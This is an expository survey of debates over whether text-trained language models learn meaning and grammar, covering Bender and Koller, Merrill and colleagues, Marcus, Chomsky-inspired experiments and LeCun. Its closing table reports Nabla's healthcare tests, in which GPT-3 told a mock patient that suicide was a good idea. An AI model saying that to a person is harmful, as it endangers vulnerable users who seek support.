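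### What Bender and Koller exempt

The thesis applies only to systems trained purely to predict text. Bender and Koller say several other kinds of training could teach at least some meaning, and labs have since used all of them.

| What they allow | Why it goes beyond form | Later training that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled tasks | The labels state how pieces of text relate in meaning | Fine-tuning on instructions paired with good answers |
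| Text paired with images or other perceptual data | It links words to things | Training on captioned pictures |
| Conversations with a record of whether they succeeded | It shows which uses of language work | Reinforcement learning from human ratings of a model's answers |
| Unit tests in computer code | They pair inputs with outputs | Training that runs a model's code and rewards it for passing tests |

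The right-hand column applies their reasons to methods that mostly became common after 2020, and the reasons fit some of these methods less closely than others. Human ratings are probably the most important case. OpenAI used them for InstructGPT in January 2022 and later for ChatGPT. A rating gives the model information about intent, because it depends on whether an answer did what a person wanted. Potts said in the 2023 interview that this kind of training "takes us way beyond self-supervision". In Gubelmann's summary, the philosophers Mollo and Millière go further and think that the grounding problem does apply to language models, but that reinforcement learning can solve it by tying the models' words causally to the world through people.

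Bender and Koller's claim applies to BERT before fine-tuning, GPT-2 and the GPT-3 of 2020, which learned only from text. The success of a modern chatbot cannot refute the claim, because chatbots also learn from other data, such as human ratings. Only text-only models can test it, and researchers have since run experiments on some. But exempting models that learn from other data also makes the paper a much weaker warning about scale. A company could spend nearly all its computation on predicting text, add some captioned pictures and human ratings at the end, and the claim would no longer apply to its model.

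The line between form and grounding is also hard to draw. A label such as "entailed" is a string of letters like any other, and so is "TL;DR", the cue used to make GPT-2 produce summaries. Bender and Koller say that such a cue might count as a signal beyond pure form, depending on one's perspective. They describe GitHub code as pure form but later concede that it contains unit tests, short checks that a function gives the right output for a given input. They write that a learner could conceivably pick up the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognize and interpret them. If so, what counts as form depends on what the learner can notice.

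Bender and Koller made their most striking concession about translation. In 2018 researchers had built systems that learned to translate from separate texts in two languages, without any translated sentences. Bender and Koller wrote that if these systems became as accurate as those trained on translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. Few skeptics of the period named a result that would count against them so plainly. But in the next sentence Bender and Koller suggested that accurate translation might not require understanding, which would let them keep their conclusion. Anyone who makes that argument can no longer use translation as a test of meaning, and it's not clear why other tests conducted in text would be more reliable.

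### How little grounding would be enough

The most damaging reply grants that text alone is not quite enough, then asks how much more a learner needs. Michael imagines that the octopus has listened long enough to know where every colour word lies on the scales from light to dark, warm to cool, and vivid to washed out. He doesn't know what any of these scales looks like. He then follows the cable to the surface, meets A and asks her to show him something light, something warm and something vivid, along with their opposites. He can immediately pick out lavender, though nobody has ever shown it to him. Michael concludes that the octopus learned the word "partly underwater, and partly on land."

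Bender conceded something like this in the chat. She wrote that language has a lot of structure, so a learner who gets "a toe hold somewhere" can in principle combine it with that structure and get a long way. Graham Neubig, an NLP researcher, suggested there that training on form might produce representations with the same structure as meaning, which a little grounding could then connect to the world. Statisticians do something similar when they infer a hidden cause from its visible effects. A learner might therefore recover most of the structure of meaning from data that doesn't contain meaning itself.

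Michael also thinks a learner can use unit tests without special equipment, as an ordinary part of predicting code. In Java, a line that begins "assertEquals(f(x)," nearly always continues with the value of f(x), so a model that has to predict the next item must in effect work out what the function does. Code also contains less obvious clues. For example, programs nearly always look up items in a list by positions that exist, which reveals something about the numbers involved.

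Potts suggested in a 2020 blog post that ordinary prose can carry information about the world, much as a unit test carries information about a program, because people tend to say things that are true. The tendency is far from reliable. Michael notes that writers are more likely to mention a black sheep than a white one, because white sheep are not worth mentioning. Potts concluded that there was no reason to think language models could not achieve understanding. He was more cautious in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), written with Thomas Icard and others, which called skepticism about future models possibly "premature" but said it was by no means obvious that such models would succeed. This argument shifts the burden of proof but does not show that any model has achieved understanding.

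Michael thinks Bender and Koller's octopus is a poor test but a good way to see how B's replies come about. B thinks about a situation, while a model may only be recalling text about similar ones. A learner that never acts may also be unable to tell real causes from the habits of the people who wrote the text. If programmers choose test cases in some systematic way, for example, a model could mistake their choices for the rules of Java. Language modeling also gives no special status to truth. A model learns what encyclopedias report, what people believe and what the news covers, which only partly overlap with the facts. Someone who wants true answers has to define that task and supply the data for it, even with a larger model.

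*Language Models Understand Us, Poorly* (2022) rejects the claim about data but still distrusts scale. It accepts that enough data and parameters should in theory produce a system that nobody could tell from a human over a wire, but doubts that scale alone is a realistic way to get there.

### A theorem about assertions

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) formalized the argument over unit tests mathematically in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. They asked what a learner could work out from the best information that assertions could ever provide.

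In their model, an expression e has a value in a context κ, the text around it. The learner may consult an oracle, a source that always answers correctly:

ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if e and e′ have the same value in the context κ, and 0 otherwise

This is more than any real text offers, because the learner can choose its questions. It must use the answers to build a representation of each expression. A second program, which cannot consult the oracle, then receives two of these representations and a context, and must decide whether the two expressions have the same value in that context. The learner succeeds, or "emulates" the language, if the second program is always right.

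A language is strongly transparent if each expression has a single value that never changes with context, as in simple arithmetic. In their first theorem, Merrill and colleagues prove that a learner can emulate every such language. For each expression, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and uses the oracle to find the first one that equals the expression. It then represents the expression by that string's position, so "2+6" and "5+3" both get the position of "8". The search always ends because the expression itself is on the list. Two expressions get the same position exactly when they have the same value.

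In most languages, the same expression can mean different things in different contexts. In Python, x can be 2 in one program and 7 in another, and in English "she" refers to different people. For such languages, the second theorem gives a case where the learner must fail. The programs in it define a function that returns whether a number n is less than M, a constant that the learner is not told and that may be infinite. The learner has to represent the function well enough to determine whether it has the same value as True for any n.

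Suppose M is infinite. Then the function always returns True, and the oracle answers yes to every question. The learner has to stop asking at some point, say after trying numbers up to 1,000. But if M had been 1,001, it would have received the same answers and built the same representations. At n = 1,001, the function returns True if M is infinite and False if M is 1,001, so the second program must be wrong in one of these cases. A learner that tries larger numbers before stopping has the same problem with a larger M.

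Merrill and colleagues conclude that assertions do not always provide enough signal, which strengthens what Bender and Koller said about code. The proof is sound, but it supports the case against text less than that suggests. A learner who could run the programs and see what they print would get the same answers as from the oracle. After any finite number of runs, it still could not tell whether M was 1,001 or infinite. No finite amount of evidence can settle a question about an unlimited range, even for a grounded learner. This difficulty disappears once the range has a limit. If n never exceeds a million, about twenty well-chosen questions are enough, because each one can halve the range in which M might lie.

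Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect these to be harder, since the meaning of a word like "that" can depend on things no text records. Their definition of success also allows no mistakes, a standard that people who understand English do not meet. The theorem does establish that some implicit grounding in the text is not necessarily enough.

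### Meaning without reference

The remaining replies dispute what meaning is. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) separate meaning from reference, the link between a word and the thing it picks out. They argue that much of a concept's meaning is its conceptual role, or how it relates to other concepts. Someone who has never seen a bankruptcy can understand the word by knowing how it relates to debts, courts and creditors. The octopus could learn many such connections from the cable. Piantadosi and Hill take the success of large language models as a sign that the models have learned conceptual roles, and so have some meaning, even if they have never encountered the things the words refer to.

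Bender and Koller had answered an objection of this kind in advance, arguing that relations among expressions, however deep, leave out what language is for, which is to convey intents. By their definition, which no experiment can show to be false, a conceptual role is not meaning. But their claim about behaviour could still be false. If knowing how "rope", "weight" and "throw" relate is enough to give A sensible advice about her catapult, the octopus passes the test, even if what he knows isn't meaning by their definition.

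Mandelkern and Linzen, whose argument Gubelmann summarizes, argue instead that a model's words can refer to real things because of the history of its training text. The idea is familiar from the philosophy of names. A student who has only read about Aristotle can still refer to him, because the name was passed down through a chain of people that leads back to him. In the same way, "coconut" in the octopus's message could refer to coconuts because he got the word from people who had handled them.

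This answers one part of the complaint, that a text-trained model's words cannot be about anything. It would not help the octopus pick a coconut from a pile of fruit or give the octopus an intent. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) recall an old distinction between linguistic meaning, which an expression has in every context, and speaker meaning, which is what someone uses it to get across. Conceptual roles and chains of reference both bear on linguistic meaning. Neither reply shows that a model wants to get anything across, and Bender and Koller's M is a relation between expressions and what speakers want to get across.

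### Bender's position in 2026

Bender has not softened this position. Lecture slides by Bender (2026) repeat the octopus argument in much the same terms, saying that a learner with access only to form learns only patterns in form. Another piece, a set of "frequently unasked questions" titled *Stochastic Parrots* after the phrase Bender helped make famous in 2021, calls language models synthetic text extruding machines.

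Bender has since broadened her criticism, however. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She argues that it began as a way to attract funding for unrelated projects, and that marketers now use it to suggest that one kind of machine folds proteins, plays chess and writes text. Her advice has also changed. In 2020 Bender and Koller hoped to encourage "a healthy, but not exaggerated, optimism" about research that built on large language models. In August 2026, announcing a newsletter article, Bender (2026) urged readers to leave an "untenable, uncomfortable middle ground" and move to firm resistance.

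## Linguists and Gary Marcus: the case for built-in structure

Bender and Koller blamed the training data, because text leaves out what people use words for. Gary Marcus and many linguists instead blamed the model itself. They thought children learn language so well because they are born with some of the necessary structure, whereas GPT-2 began with almost none.

### Innate grammar

Nativism is the view that human language and thought depend on innate structure as well as learning. Its best-known modern defender, the linguist Noam Chomsky, argues that children are born with a universal grammar, which limits the languages they can learn. Empiricists think people need very little innate structure and learn almost everything from experience, a view that many trace to the 17th-century philosopher John Locke.

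The main argument for universal grammar is the poverty of the stimulus. The sentences a child hears fit many grammars, yet children reliably arrive at the right one, so something besides the sentences must guide them. Tal Linzen illustrates this with English questions in *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018). To turn "My walrus can giggle" into a question, a speaker moves "can" to the front. A child who has heard only short sentences like this could conclude that speakers move the first auxiliary verb ("can", "will", "is") in the sentence, or that they move the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules produce "Can my walrus giggle?"

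Moving the first auxiliary, "will", to the front of "My walrus that will eat can giggle" produces "Will my walrus that eat can giggle?", which no English speaker would say. Sentences that show why a rule based on word order fails are so rare that a child may never hear one. Chomsky concluded that children never consider such a rule, because they are innately limited to rules about sentence structure.

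Chomsky also had an older argument against learning grammar from statistics. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) describes it as the origin of generative linguistics, the school Chomsky founded. In 1957 he compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse order. Neither makes sense, but only the original order is grammatical. He reasoned that neither had presumably ever occurred in English, so any statistical model would have to rule out both equally.

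GPT-2 looked like a test of these ideas. It has no built-in categories such as noun and verb, no built-in sentence trees and no built-in rules for moving words around. In The Gradient, Marcus called it "the antithesis to almost everything Noam Chomsky has argued about language". If such a system learned English from raw text, it would be hard to argue that learning a grammar requires an innate one.

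### Linguists and neural networks before GPT-3

Linguists had already argued about neural networks in the 1980s. In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland built a small network that learned to put English verbs into the past tense. Two years later Steven Pinker and Alan Prince published a long critique of it, pointing out that it made mistakes children rarely or never make. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, recalls that the network gave "membled" as the past tense of "mail". According to *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (2018), the critique was so successful that many linguists and cognitive scientists still rejected neural networks thirty years later, although newer ones formed past tenses almost perfectly.

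Some generative linguists made definite predictions. In 2015, Everaert and colleagues wrote that statistical methods could not tell "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from the ungrammatical "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" unless someone built in certain formal structures. Their doubts were understandable. Futrell and Mahowald quote output from one of the best networks of 2011 that includes the phrase "consistent street forests".

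By 2018 some linguists wanted to reconcile their field with neural network research. Joe Pater called for a fusion of the two in an article that the journal *Language* published with replies from other researchers. In one reply, Linzen agreed and added that networks could test claims about innateness. If linguists claim that nobody can learn a construction without a particular innate constraint, researchers can train a network without that constraint and see whether it learns the construction.

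#### Testing a network's grammar

The probability a language model gives a sentence depends on how common the words are, as well as on the grammar. GPT-2 gives "Snails died the old" about 64 times the probability of "The ancient crustaceans expired". So instead of comparing whole sentences, researchers test grammar by giving a model the start of a sentence, such as "The length of the forewings", and comparing the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word. The verb should agree with "length", but the closer noun, "forewings", would take "are". In one set of such sentences, GPT-2 gave the correct verb the higher probability every time when the subject was plural and 79 percent of the time when it was singular. People get about 85 percent right.

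In *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning*, Linzen and Baroni (2020) surveyed dozens of experiments of this kind a month before GPT-3 appeared. Most used recurrent networks. In one, Gulordava and colleagues trained networks only to predict the next word, then tested them in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian. In Italian, the one language in which they tested people, the network did only moderately worse than the people. The networks did only slightly worse when the researchers replaced the meaningful words in the test sentences with random ones, in the spirit of Chomsky's "colorless green ideas", although a model that merely remembered which words go together should have failed.

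Lakretz and colleagues switched off the units in one of these networks one at a time. They found two units that tracked whether the subject was singular or plural, and these were connected to a group of units that followed the structure of the sentence. This system could handle only one subject at a time. In "The kid that the parents of our neighbour like is tall", the network made more errors on "like" than on "is", although "is" is much further from its subject. The two units were still storing the singular "kid", so for "like" the network relied on nearby nouns, and "neighbour" led it towards the singular "likes".

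In his 2018 reply, Linzen also warns against judging models by their average error. In English Wikipedia, 95 percent of verbs have no misleading noun between them and their subject, and only 0.25 percent have three or more. A model can therefore get nearly all the hard cases wrong without a noticeable rise in its average error. Tran and colleagues found that an early transformer predicted words better on average than a recurrent network but made three times as many mistakes when there were four misleading nouns.

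#### The walrus experiment

McCoy, Frank and Linzen tested the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument by training several kinds of network to turn statements into questions, withholding every sentence that would reveal which auxiliary to move. Some networks learned to move the auxiliary of the main clause, though nothing in their design required it. But small changes to a network, or even different random starting values, could lead it to learn the wrong rule. Only networks that processed each sentence according to its correct tree structure reliably learned the right one, and children aren't given that structure with the sentences they hear.

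This experiment was more careful than some earlier ones. In 2001 Lewis and Elman had shown that a network preferred "Is the little boy who is crying hurt?" to "Is the little boy who crying is hurt?" But a program that looks at only one preceding word turned out to have the same preference, because "who is" is more common than "who crying".

Linzen and Baroni did not think these results refuted Chomsky. They argued that "the stimulus is always poor" because any finite set of sentences fits infinitely many grammars, so every learner needs some bias toward certain ones. A neural network's biases come from its design and its starting values. If it learns a construction, this shows that the particular constraint linguists proposed is unnecessary, but not that data alone is enough.

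They also pointed out that a child hears at most ten million words a year, while they put GPT-2's training text at eight billion. At that rate a child would need 800 years to hear as many words. Children also don't learn by "reading entire libraries of books while sitting alone in a dark room". An earlier review, Baroni's *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019), concluded that networks make subtle generalizations about grammar without relying on the systematic rules that people supposedly use to combine words.

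#### A complaint about indifference

In 2019 nostalgebraist complained that famous psycholinguists were ignoring the most interesting thing about GPT-2, which was that it could write page after page of grammatical English in many styles. The blogger had read Pinker and Marcus as a teenager, when programs struggled with the past tense, let alone a paragraph. Now Pinker and Marcus mostly discussed GPT-2's lack of common sense. Either GPT-2 had somehow acquired the structure that linguists considered essential, or a system could write well without it. Nostalgebraist thought that either would be a major discovery about language.

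The complaint was hardest on Marcus, who had argued in a 2001 book that some neural networks manipulate symbols without being designed to, and that researchers should ask which designs succeed and why. Nostalgebraist wanted him to ask this about the transformer. A year later, the blogger admitted exaggerating how closely the transformer matched what Marcus had wanted in 2001, since nobody had designed it to contain knowledge of language. The complaint was also unfair to linguists such as Linzen, who had spent years asking what networks learn. But it was a reasonable objection to anyone who had said that networks could not learn grammar, then dismissed grammar as the easy part once they learned it.

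### Marcus's case against deep learning

Marcus set out his general argument in January 2018, before BERT or GPT-2 existed. His paper lists ten problems with deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. For example, deep learning needs enormous amounts of data, struggles to draw conclusions that a text does not state, and does not distinguish causes from correlations. He attributed many of these problems to the fact that networks do well on cases similar to their training examples but badly on others.

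Marcus's simplest evidence was an experiment from 1997. He trained small networks to copy numbers written in binary, using only even numbers as examples. The networks learned to copy even numbers, including ones they had never seen. But when given 15, which is 1111 in binary, they answered 1110, or 14.

Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the last output unit could be right every time by producing 0. Each output unit in such a network has its own parameters, so it learns nothing about copying from the other units. A person sees a rule with a variable in it, f(x) = x, and applies it to any number. Marcus thought that much of language and reasoning depends on rules with variables, and that infants can learn simple ones from two minutes of speech.

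The experiment's result does not apply directly to GPT-2, because a transformer uses the same parameters at every position in a text and can apply what it learns at one position to the others. Marcus acknowledged that image-recognition networks had a similar solution, but replied that deep learning still had no general one.

Marcus also wrote that deep learning "currently lacks a mechanism for learning abstractions through explicit, verbal definition". His example was that if someone tells you a "schmister" is a sister aged between 10 and 21, you can immediately work out whether you have one. Two years later, GPT-3 could use the made-up verb "to screeg" in a sentence after reading its definition. That is easier than working out whether you have a schmister, but it was still the kind of learning that Marcus had said was missing.

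Marcus did not want researchers to give up deep learning. He called it "one tool among many" and worried that its success would keep the field from looking for the others.

### Trophies, cookies and frogs

Marcus's January 2020 article was fairer to GPT-2 than its reputation suggests. He wrote that GPT-2's sentences were almost always grammatical and usually idiomatic, that it stayed on topic and kept to the characters in a story, and that it coped remarkably well with typing errors. It could sometimes answer simple factual questions, such as what it is called when the moon blocks the sun. He was also impressed that this came from a single algorithm and a large body of text, without engineers writing rules about boats or animals.

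Marcus then gave GPT-2 descriptions of simple situations to continue. The next month, *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) gave more examples and proposed an alternative.

| Situation in the prompt | GPT-2's answer |
|---|---|
| Someone puts two trophies on a table and adds another. How many are there? | "five trophies and I'm like, 'Well, I can live with that, right?" |
| Four plates have one cookie each. How many cookies are there? | "24, 5 as a topping and 2 as the filling" |
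| There are six frogs on a log. Two leave and three join. How many are there? | "seventeen" |
| Someone left clothes at the dry cleaner's and hasn't collected them. Where are they? | "at my mom's house" |
| A glass bottle of water breaks. What will the water probably do? | "roll" |

GPT-2 nearly always gave the right kind of answer, such as a number or a place, but the wrong one. Marcus distinguished prediction from interpretation. Predicting that a number comes next is useful, but someone who understands the trophy sentence also works out that there are now three trophies on the table. People track objects and events this way as they read, and Marcus believed that GPT-2 had no means of doing so. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that the problem was a quirk of numbers, which nobody had specifically trained GPT-2 to use. Marcus then tried questions about animals, objects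 and places, and the model still failed more often than not.

Marcus presented a test at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in December 2019, and GPT-2 answered about 20.6 percent of the questions correctly on a trial version of it. The article doesn't give a human score for comparison or the number of questions.

The examples are good evidence that GPT-2 was unreliable, but weaker evidence about what it had learned, because its answers, as Marcus noted, varied wildly from one attempt to the next. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 40 percent will usually be wrong when it samples a word at random from its probabilities, as will a model that has learned nothing. Linzen's method would have been more informative. Marcus could have compared the probabilities of "three" and "five" after the trophy sentence, then changed the number of trophies to see whether the probabilities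 changed with it.

Marcus drew a much larger conclusion, calling GPT-2 "a monumental experiment in Locke's hypothesis" that had so far failed. His conclusion combines two kinds of nativism. Chomsky argues for innate grammar, while the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues for innate ways of thinking about physical objects, such as expecting them to continue to exist. GPT-2's errors with trophies and laundry fit Spelke's view, but its grammar, which Marcus praised, counted against the claim that nobody can learn syntax without innate syntax. GPT-2's results also could not show what a larger model would do, though Marcus allowed for this with the words "so far".

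### A disagreement about text

Marcus, Bender and Koller all denied that GPT-2 understood language, but they gave incompatible reasons. Some of GPT-2's defenders said it was unfair to expect understanding from a system trained only on text. In a footnote, Marcus called this excuse "absurd", because people understand things from text alone all the time. His example was the short story "For sale: baby shoes, never worn", which readers understand without a picture.

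Bender and Koller had an easy answer because the story's readers already know what babies and shoes are. They never denied that someone who has connected words to the world can learn a great deal from text. Marcus gave a better example in *The Next Decade in AI*: blind children develop rich internal models of the world without any visual input. This is a good reason to doubt that a learner needs pictures. But blind children also touch things and talk to people, and both give them the grounding that Bender and Koller thought GPT-2 lacked.

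Bender and Koller would therefore have given researchers different advice from Marcus. On their account, training a model on photographs with captions could teach it at least some meaning. Marcus thought images might help but would not supply the internal model that GPT-2 lacked, so he wanted to change the system's design.

### Marcus's hybrid systems

Marcus proposed combining neural networks with older methods from AI. His goal was "robust" intelligence, which can apply what it knows as reliably as an ordinary adult. He contrasted this with "pointillistic" intelligence, which handles one case and then fails on another that looks almost the same. His proposal had four parts:

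1. A hybrid design that combines learning from data with operations on symbols, such as rules that apply to any value of a variable.
2. A large store of knowledge, some of it abstract or about causes.
3. Procedures for reasoning with that knowledge.
4. Cognitive models, which record what exists in a situation, what its properties are and how things are related. Other researchers call this a world model.

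Marcus compares a cognitive model to a video game's record of each character's health, location and possessions. The game updates the record after every move and uses it to determine what happens next. A system like this might answer the question about dry cleaning by recording from the first sentence that the clothes are at the dry cleaner's. Nobody has collected them, so the entry would be unchanged when the system looked up where they are. It could not answer "at my mom's house" unless something in the story had moved the clothes there.

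SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd wrote around 1970, was a precedent. It kept a model of some coloured blocks on a table and could answer complicated questions about them, but the model covered nothing else. Futrell and Mahowald recount how decades of attempts to build translators and parsers from hand-written rules ran into the many exceptions in ordinary language. Marcus wanted a hybrid, rather than a return to the rule-based systems of the 1970s, because he hoped that neural networks could help with these exceptions.

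Marcus also disputed Sutton's claim that general methods with more computation always win in the end. He argued that Sutton's examples, such as Go and speech recognition, have fixed rules or a fixed set of answers, while common sense has neither. When the Apollo 13 astronauts were running out of air, for example, their engineers had to improvise an air filter, and no amount of practice at a game would have prepared them for that. This is a fair objection to Sutton's evidence, but it doesn't show that computation fails on open-ended problems. Researchers had only begun to test that by training models like GPT-2.

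Marcus's central claim was that AI systems that do not reason over detailed internal models of the world "will forever resemble GPT-2". This is more cautious than it sounds, because it doesn't require engineers to build the models by hand. A network might develop one while learning to predict text, which is roughly what Branwen expected. If a larger language model came to track trophies and laundry reliably, Marcus could keep his central claim by saying that it must have acquired a cognitive model, but he would have been wrong to forecast that more data and better networks would not be enough.

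### Whether language models refute Chomsky

In 2023 the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi published the paper *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*. He argued that linguists should rebuild their theories on large neural networks, the only artificial systems that had learned to use language as people do.

Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, replied that people learn language from several orders of magnitude less data than language models do. They called this the central mystery of language learning, which a system trained on most of the internet does not solve.

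Pinker separates the engineering question of whether a model can understand language from the scientific question of whether it works like a human mind. A model that cannot understand language is a poor theory of the mind, but one that can may still work differently from a mind, just as an airplane flies differently from a bird. On this view, GPT-3's failures were evidence about how the mind works in a way that a later model's successes would not be.

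Chomsky objected that language models explain too little because they can learn too much. In *Noam Chomsky and GPT-3*, Marcus quotes remarks from May 2022 in which Chomsky compared the models to a physicist whose whole theory is "Anything goes." A theory of human language should explain why people speak some kinds of language and not others, and a network that learns every kind equally well doesn't explain this.

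#### Impossible languages

Kallini and colleagues tested this last claim in 2024. They trained networks with GPT-2's design on ordinary English and on versions of the same text altered to resemble no human language. In one version, a fixed procedure shuffled the words of each sentence. In another, a marker appeared exactly four tokens from the verb. Because the rules were exact, the altered texts were in principle as predictable as English.

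The networks learned English faster than any of its impossible versions, so they did not learn all the languages equally well. Bowers and Mitchell say that only two of the impossible versions were really harder to learn, but Futrell and Mahowald, who worked on the experiment, reply that all of them were. Futrell and Mahowald also cite a 2003 study in which people learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian. If people can learn such a language, it would be odd to require that a network be unable to.

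The result does not show that the networks have anything like a universal grammar, because a general bias toward nearby information could explain much of the difference. In human languages, words that help predict each other tend to be close together. English speakers say "big brown box" and not "brown big box", for example, perhaps because boxes are so often brown. Networks that predict the next word use nearby clues more easily, and the alterations scattered those clues in several of the texts.

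#### Hard limits and soft preferences

Futrell and Mahowald think the more important lesson is about learning. Linguists and statisticians used to agree that learning is possible only if the learner cannot consider most hypotheses. They thought a learner that could consider any hypothesis would memorize its examples or settle on a bizarre rule that happened to fit them. Universal grammar was attractive because it solved this problem and explained why human languages have so much in common.

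In the late 2010s, machine learning researchers found that very large networks do not follow this rule. As a network grows, its error on new examples first falls, then rises as it becomes able to memorize the training data, then falls again. The largest networks could memorize all of that data but tend to learn simple patterns instead. This is a preference for simplicity rather than a hard limit on what they can learn. People may still have innate grammatical limits, but one can no longer argue that they must exist because learning would be impossible without them.

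Newer versions of the walrus experiment strengthen this point. Ahuja and colleagues (2025) used the same training sentences as McCoy and colleagues but trained their networks to predict text instead of turning statements into questions, and the networks learned the rule about structure. The team also trained networks on English-like text in which every subject stood right next to its verb. These networks still preferred "The key to the cabinets is on the table", although "cabinets" is next to the verb and no training sentence had shown which noun the verb should agree with. Chomsky had assumed in his argument that a learner in this position would need an innate rule about structure. These networks had biases, as every learner does, but no built-in grammar.

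Some researchers now combine the two approaches. *Not-So-Strange Love* (2026) describes a network with a generative theory of syllables built into it. The network could eventually learn languages that the theory treats as impossible, but it needed far more training data for them than for possible ones.

Many linguists remain unconvinced. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Futrell and Mahowald's article with many commentaries. In one, Bolhuis and colleagues called language models "useless for linguistics" because they are probabilistic systems trained on strings of words, while the human mind generates hierarchical structures. Futrell and Mahowald answered that a system trained on strings can still learn hierarchical structure, just as children learn grammar from a stream of sound.

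Another group of critics, Murphy and colleagues, had told models that "glart" is a kind of alien and can also mean to please someone, then asked whether "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald said they weren't sure themselves, but they considered the answers from the latest versions of ChatGPT and Claude excellent.

### What this leaves open about children

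None of these experiments explains how a child learns so much from so little input. Futrell and Mahowald accept that language models still need orders of magnitude more words than a child hears and that they learn things in a different order than children do.

Building grammar into a network reduces the amount of training text it needs. In a 2019 experiment, Futrell and colleagues trained two networks on a small amount of text. One was an ordinary recurrent network, and the other processed sentences according to their grammatical structure. Only the network with built-in structure could keep track of what a half-finished sentence still required, such as a main clause after "As the doctor studied the textbook". But an ordinary network trained on far more text did just as well. This is the tradeoff between assumptions and data that Max Welling had described in his reply to Sutton.

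A nativist can reasonably take this as a clue to how children learn language from so little data. But built-in grammar has so far reduced the amount of training text only modestly, and networks that have it still need much more language than children do. Children may have more specific innate knowledge that nobody has yet put into a network. They may instead have better general methods of learning, or they may learn more from each sentence because they can see what people are talking about and ask questions.

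Futrell and Mahowald think the burden of proof has moved to the nativists, who have never produced a working system that learns language as well as neural networks do. This is a strong argument about how to build machines but weak evidence about children, who may well have an innate grammar that no engineer knows how to copy. A network that learned English from the speech one child hears, and made the mistakes children make along the way, would be much better evidence against innate grammar than a chatbot trained on text from the internet.

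## Yann LeCun and others: learning from more than text

Marcus and the nativists thought GPT-2 had too little built into it. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, disagreed, but he also thought that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, for his work on neural networks. He believed that machines could learn most of what they need from raw data, but that text was the wrong data. Some NLP researchers held a similar view and wanted to connect language to sights, actions and other people.

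### The cake

In a 2016 keynote, LeCun compared intelligence to a cake. Reinforcement learning was the cherry, supervised learning (training on examples that people have labelled) was the icing, and unsupervised learning, which needs no labels, was the cake itself. By 2019 he had replaced "unsupervised" with "self-supervised". *Know Your Self-supervised Learning* (2023) traces this change, and *Rethinking supervised learning* (2020) quotes his explanation that the old term was "both a loaded and confusing term". In self-supervised learning, a program hides part of its data and trains a network to predict that part from the rest.

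The proportions of the cake reflect how much feedback each method provides. A program that learns a game by reward may get a single number when the game ends, and a labelled photograph supplies a single word. A network that predicts the next frame of a video gets feedback on every pixel. LeCun and his colleague Ishan Misra wrote in Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (2021) that this method uses far more feedback than the other two.

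BERT's pretraining fits this description, and LeCun was pleased with it. In *Learning From Observation*, a short piece about his hopes for 2020, he noted that BERT and related models held the records on all the major language benchmarks. Facebook had built some of these models and used one to detect hate speech in several languages. When other companies put more money into pretraining, they were spending it on the kind of learning that LeCun considered most important.

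LeCun did not think text could teach a machine most of what people know. Babies watch the world and learn that objects fall and that they still exist when out of sight. Many people can learn to drive in about 20 hours. Programs that imitated human drivers needed hundreds of thousands of hours, and programs that learned by reward needed millions. LeCun attributed the difference to a model of the world that people have before their first driving lesson, and he wanted machines to learn one from video.

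LeCun had worked on predicting video for at least ten years before language models took off. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview for the journal *Dædalus*, he recalls that he had not been particularly interested in language and did not expect self-supervised learning to succeed mainly there. Around 2020, he thought researchers would probably soon find a good way to handle uncertainty in video. Progress did come with still images. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020) reported that networks trained without labels now competed with those trained on labelled pictures. LeCun says in the interview that video proved much harder than text. He had therefore underestimated progress on text and overestimated it on video, which is a reason to trust his arguments more than his forecasts.

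### Doctor GPT-3

On 27 October 2020, LeCun wrote on Facebook that GPT-3 was "not very good" at answering questions or holding a conversation, and that other approaches did better. The Next Web's *Facebook’s chief AI scientist says GPT-3 is ‘not very good’* (2020) reported the post the next day. In a passage quoted in Robitzki's *The “Godfather of AI” Just Trashed GPT-3*, he granted that the model was entertaining and perhaps slightly useful for creative work, but said people had "completely unrealistic expectations" of it. Analytics Drift's *Yann LeCun Ruptures The GPT-3 Hype With A FB Post* quotes another passage, in which he calls GPT-3's knowledge "very shallow and disconnected from the underlying reality".

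LeCun's evidence came from Nabla, a medical technology company that two of his former Facebook colleagues had helped found. In *Doctor GPT-3*, Riera, Rousseau and Baudelaire tested GPT-3 on six healthcare tasks. They thank LeCun for reading a draft.

| Job | What GPT-3 did |
|---|---|
| Booking appointments | Offered 7 p.m. to a patient who had set a limit of 6 p.m. |
| Checking insurance | Found the $10 charge for an X-ray in a four-page table, but could not add up the charges for several exams |
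| Mental health support | Told a mock patient that suicide was a good idea, and suggested recycling more as a cure for stress |
| Summarizing medical documents | Left out important details and had trouble connecting causes with consequences |
| Answering medical questions | Mixed right answers with wrong ones that were just as well written, and gave no references |
| Diagnosis | Ignored a girl's fever, mentioned a rash she did not have, and in another case missed a blood clot in the lung |

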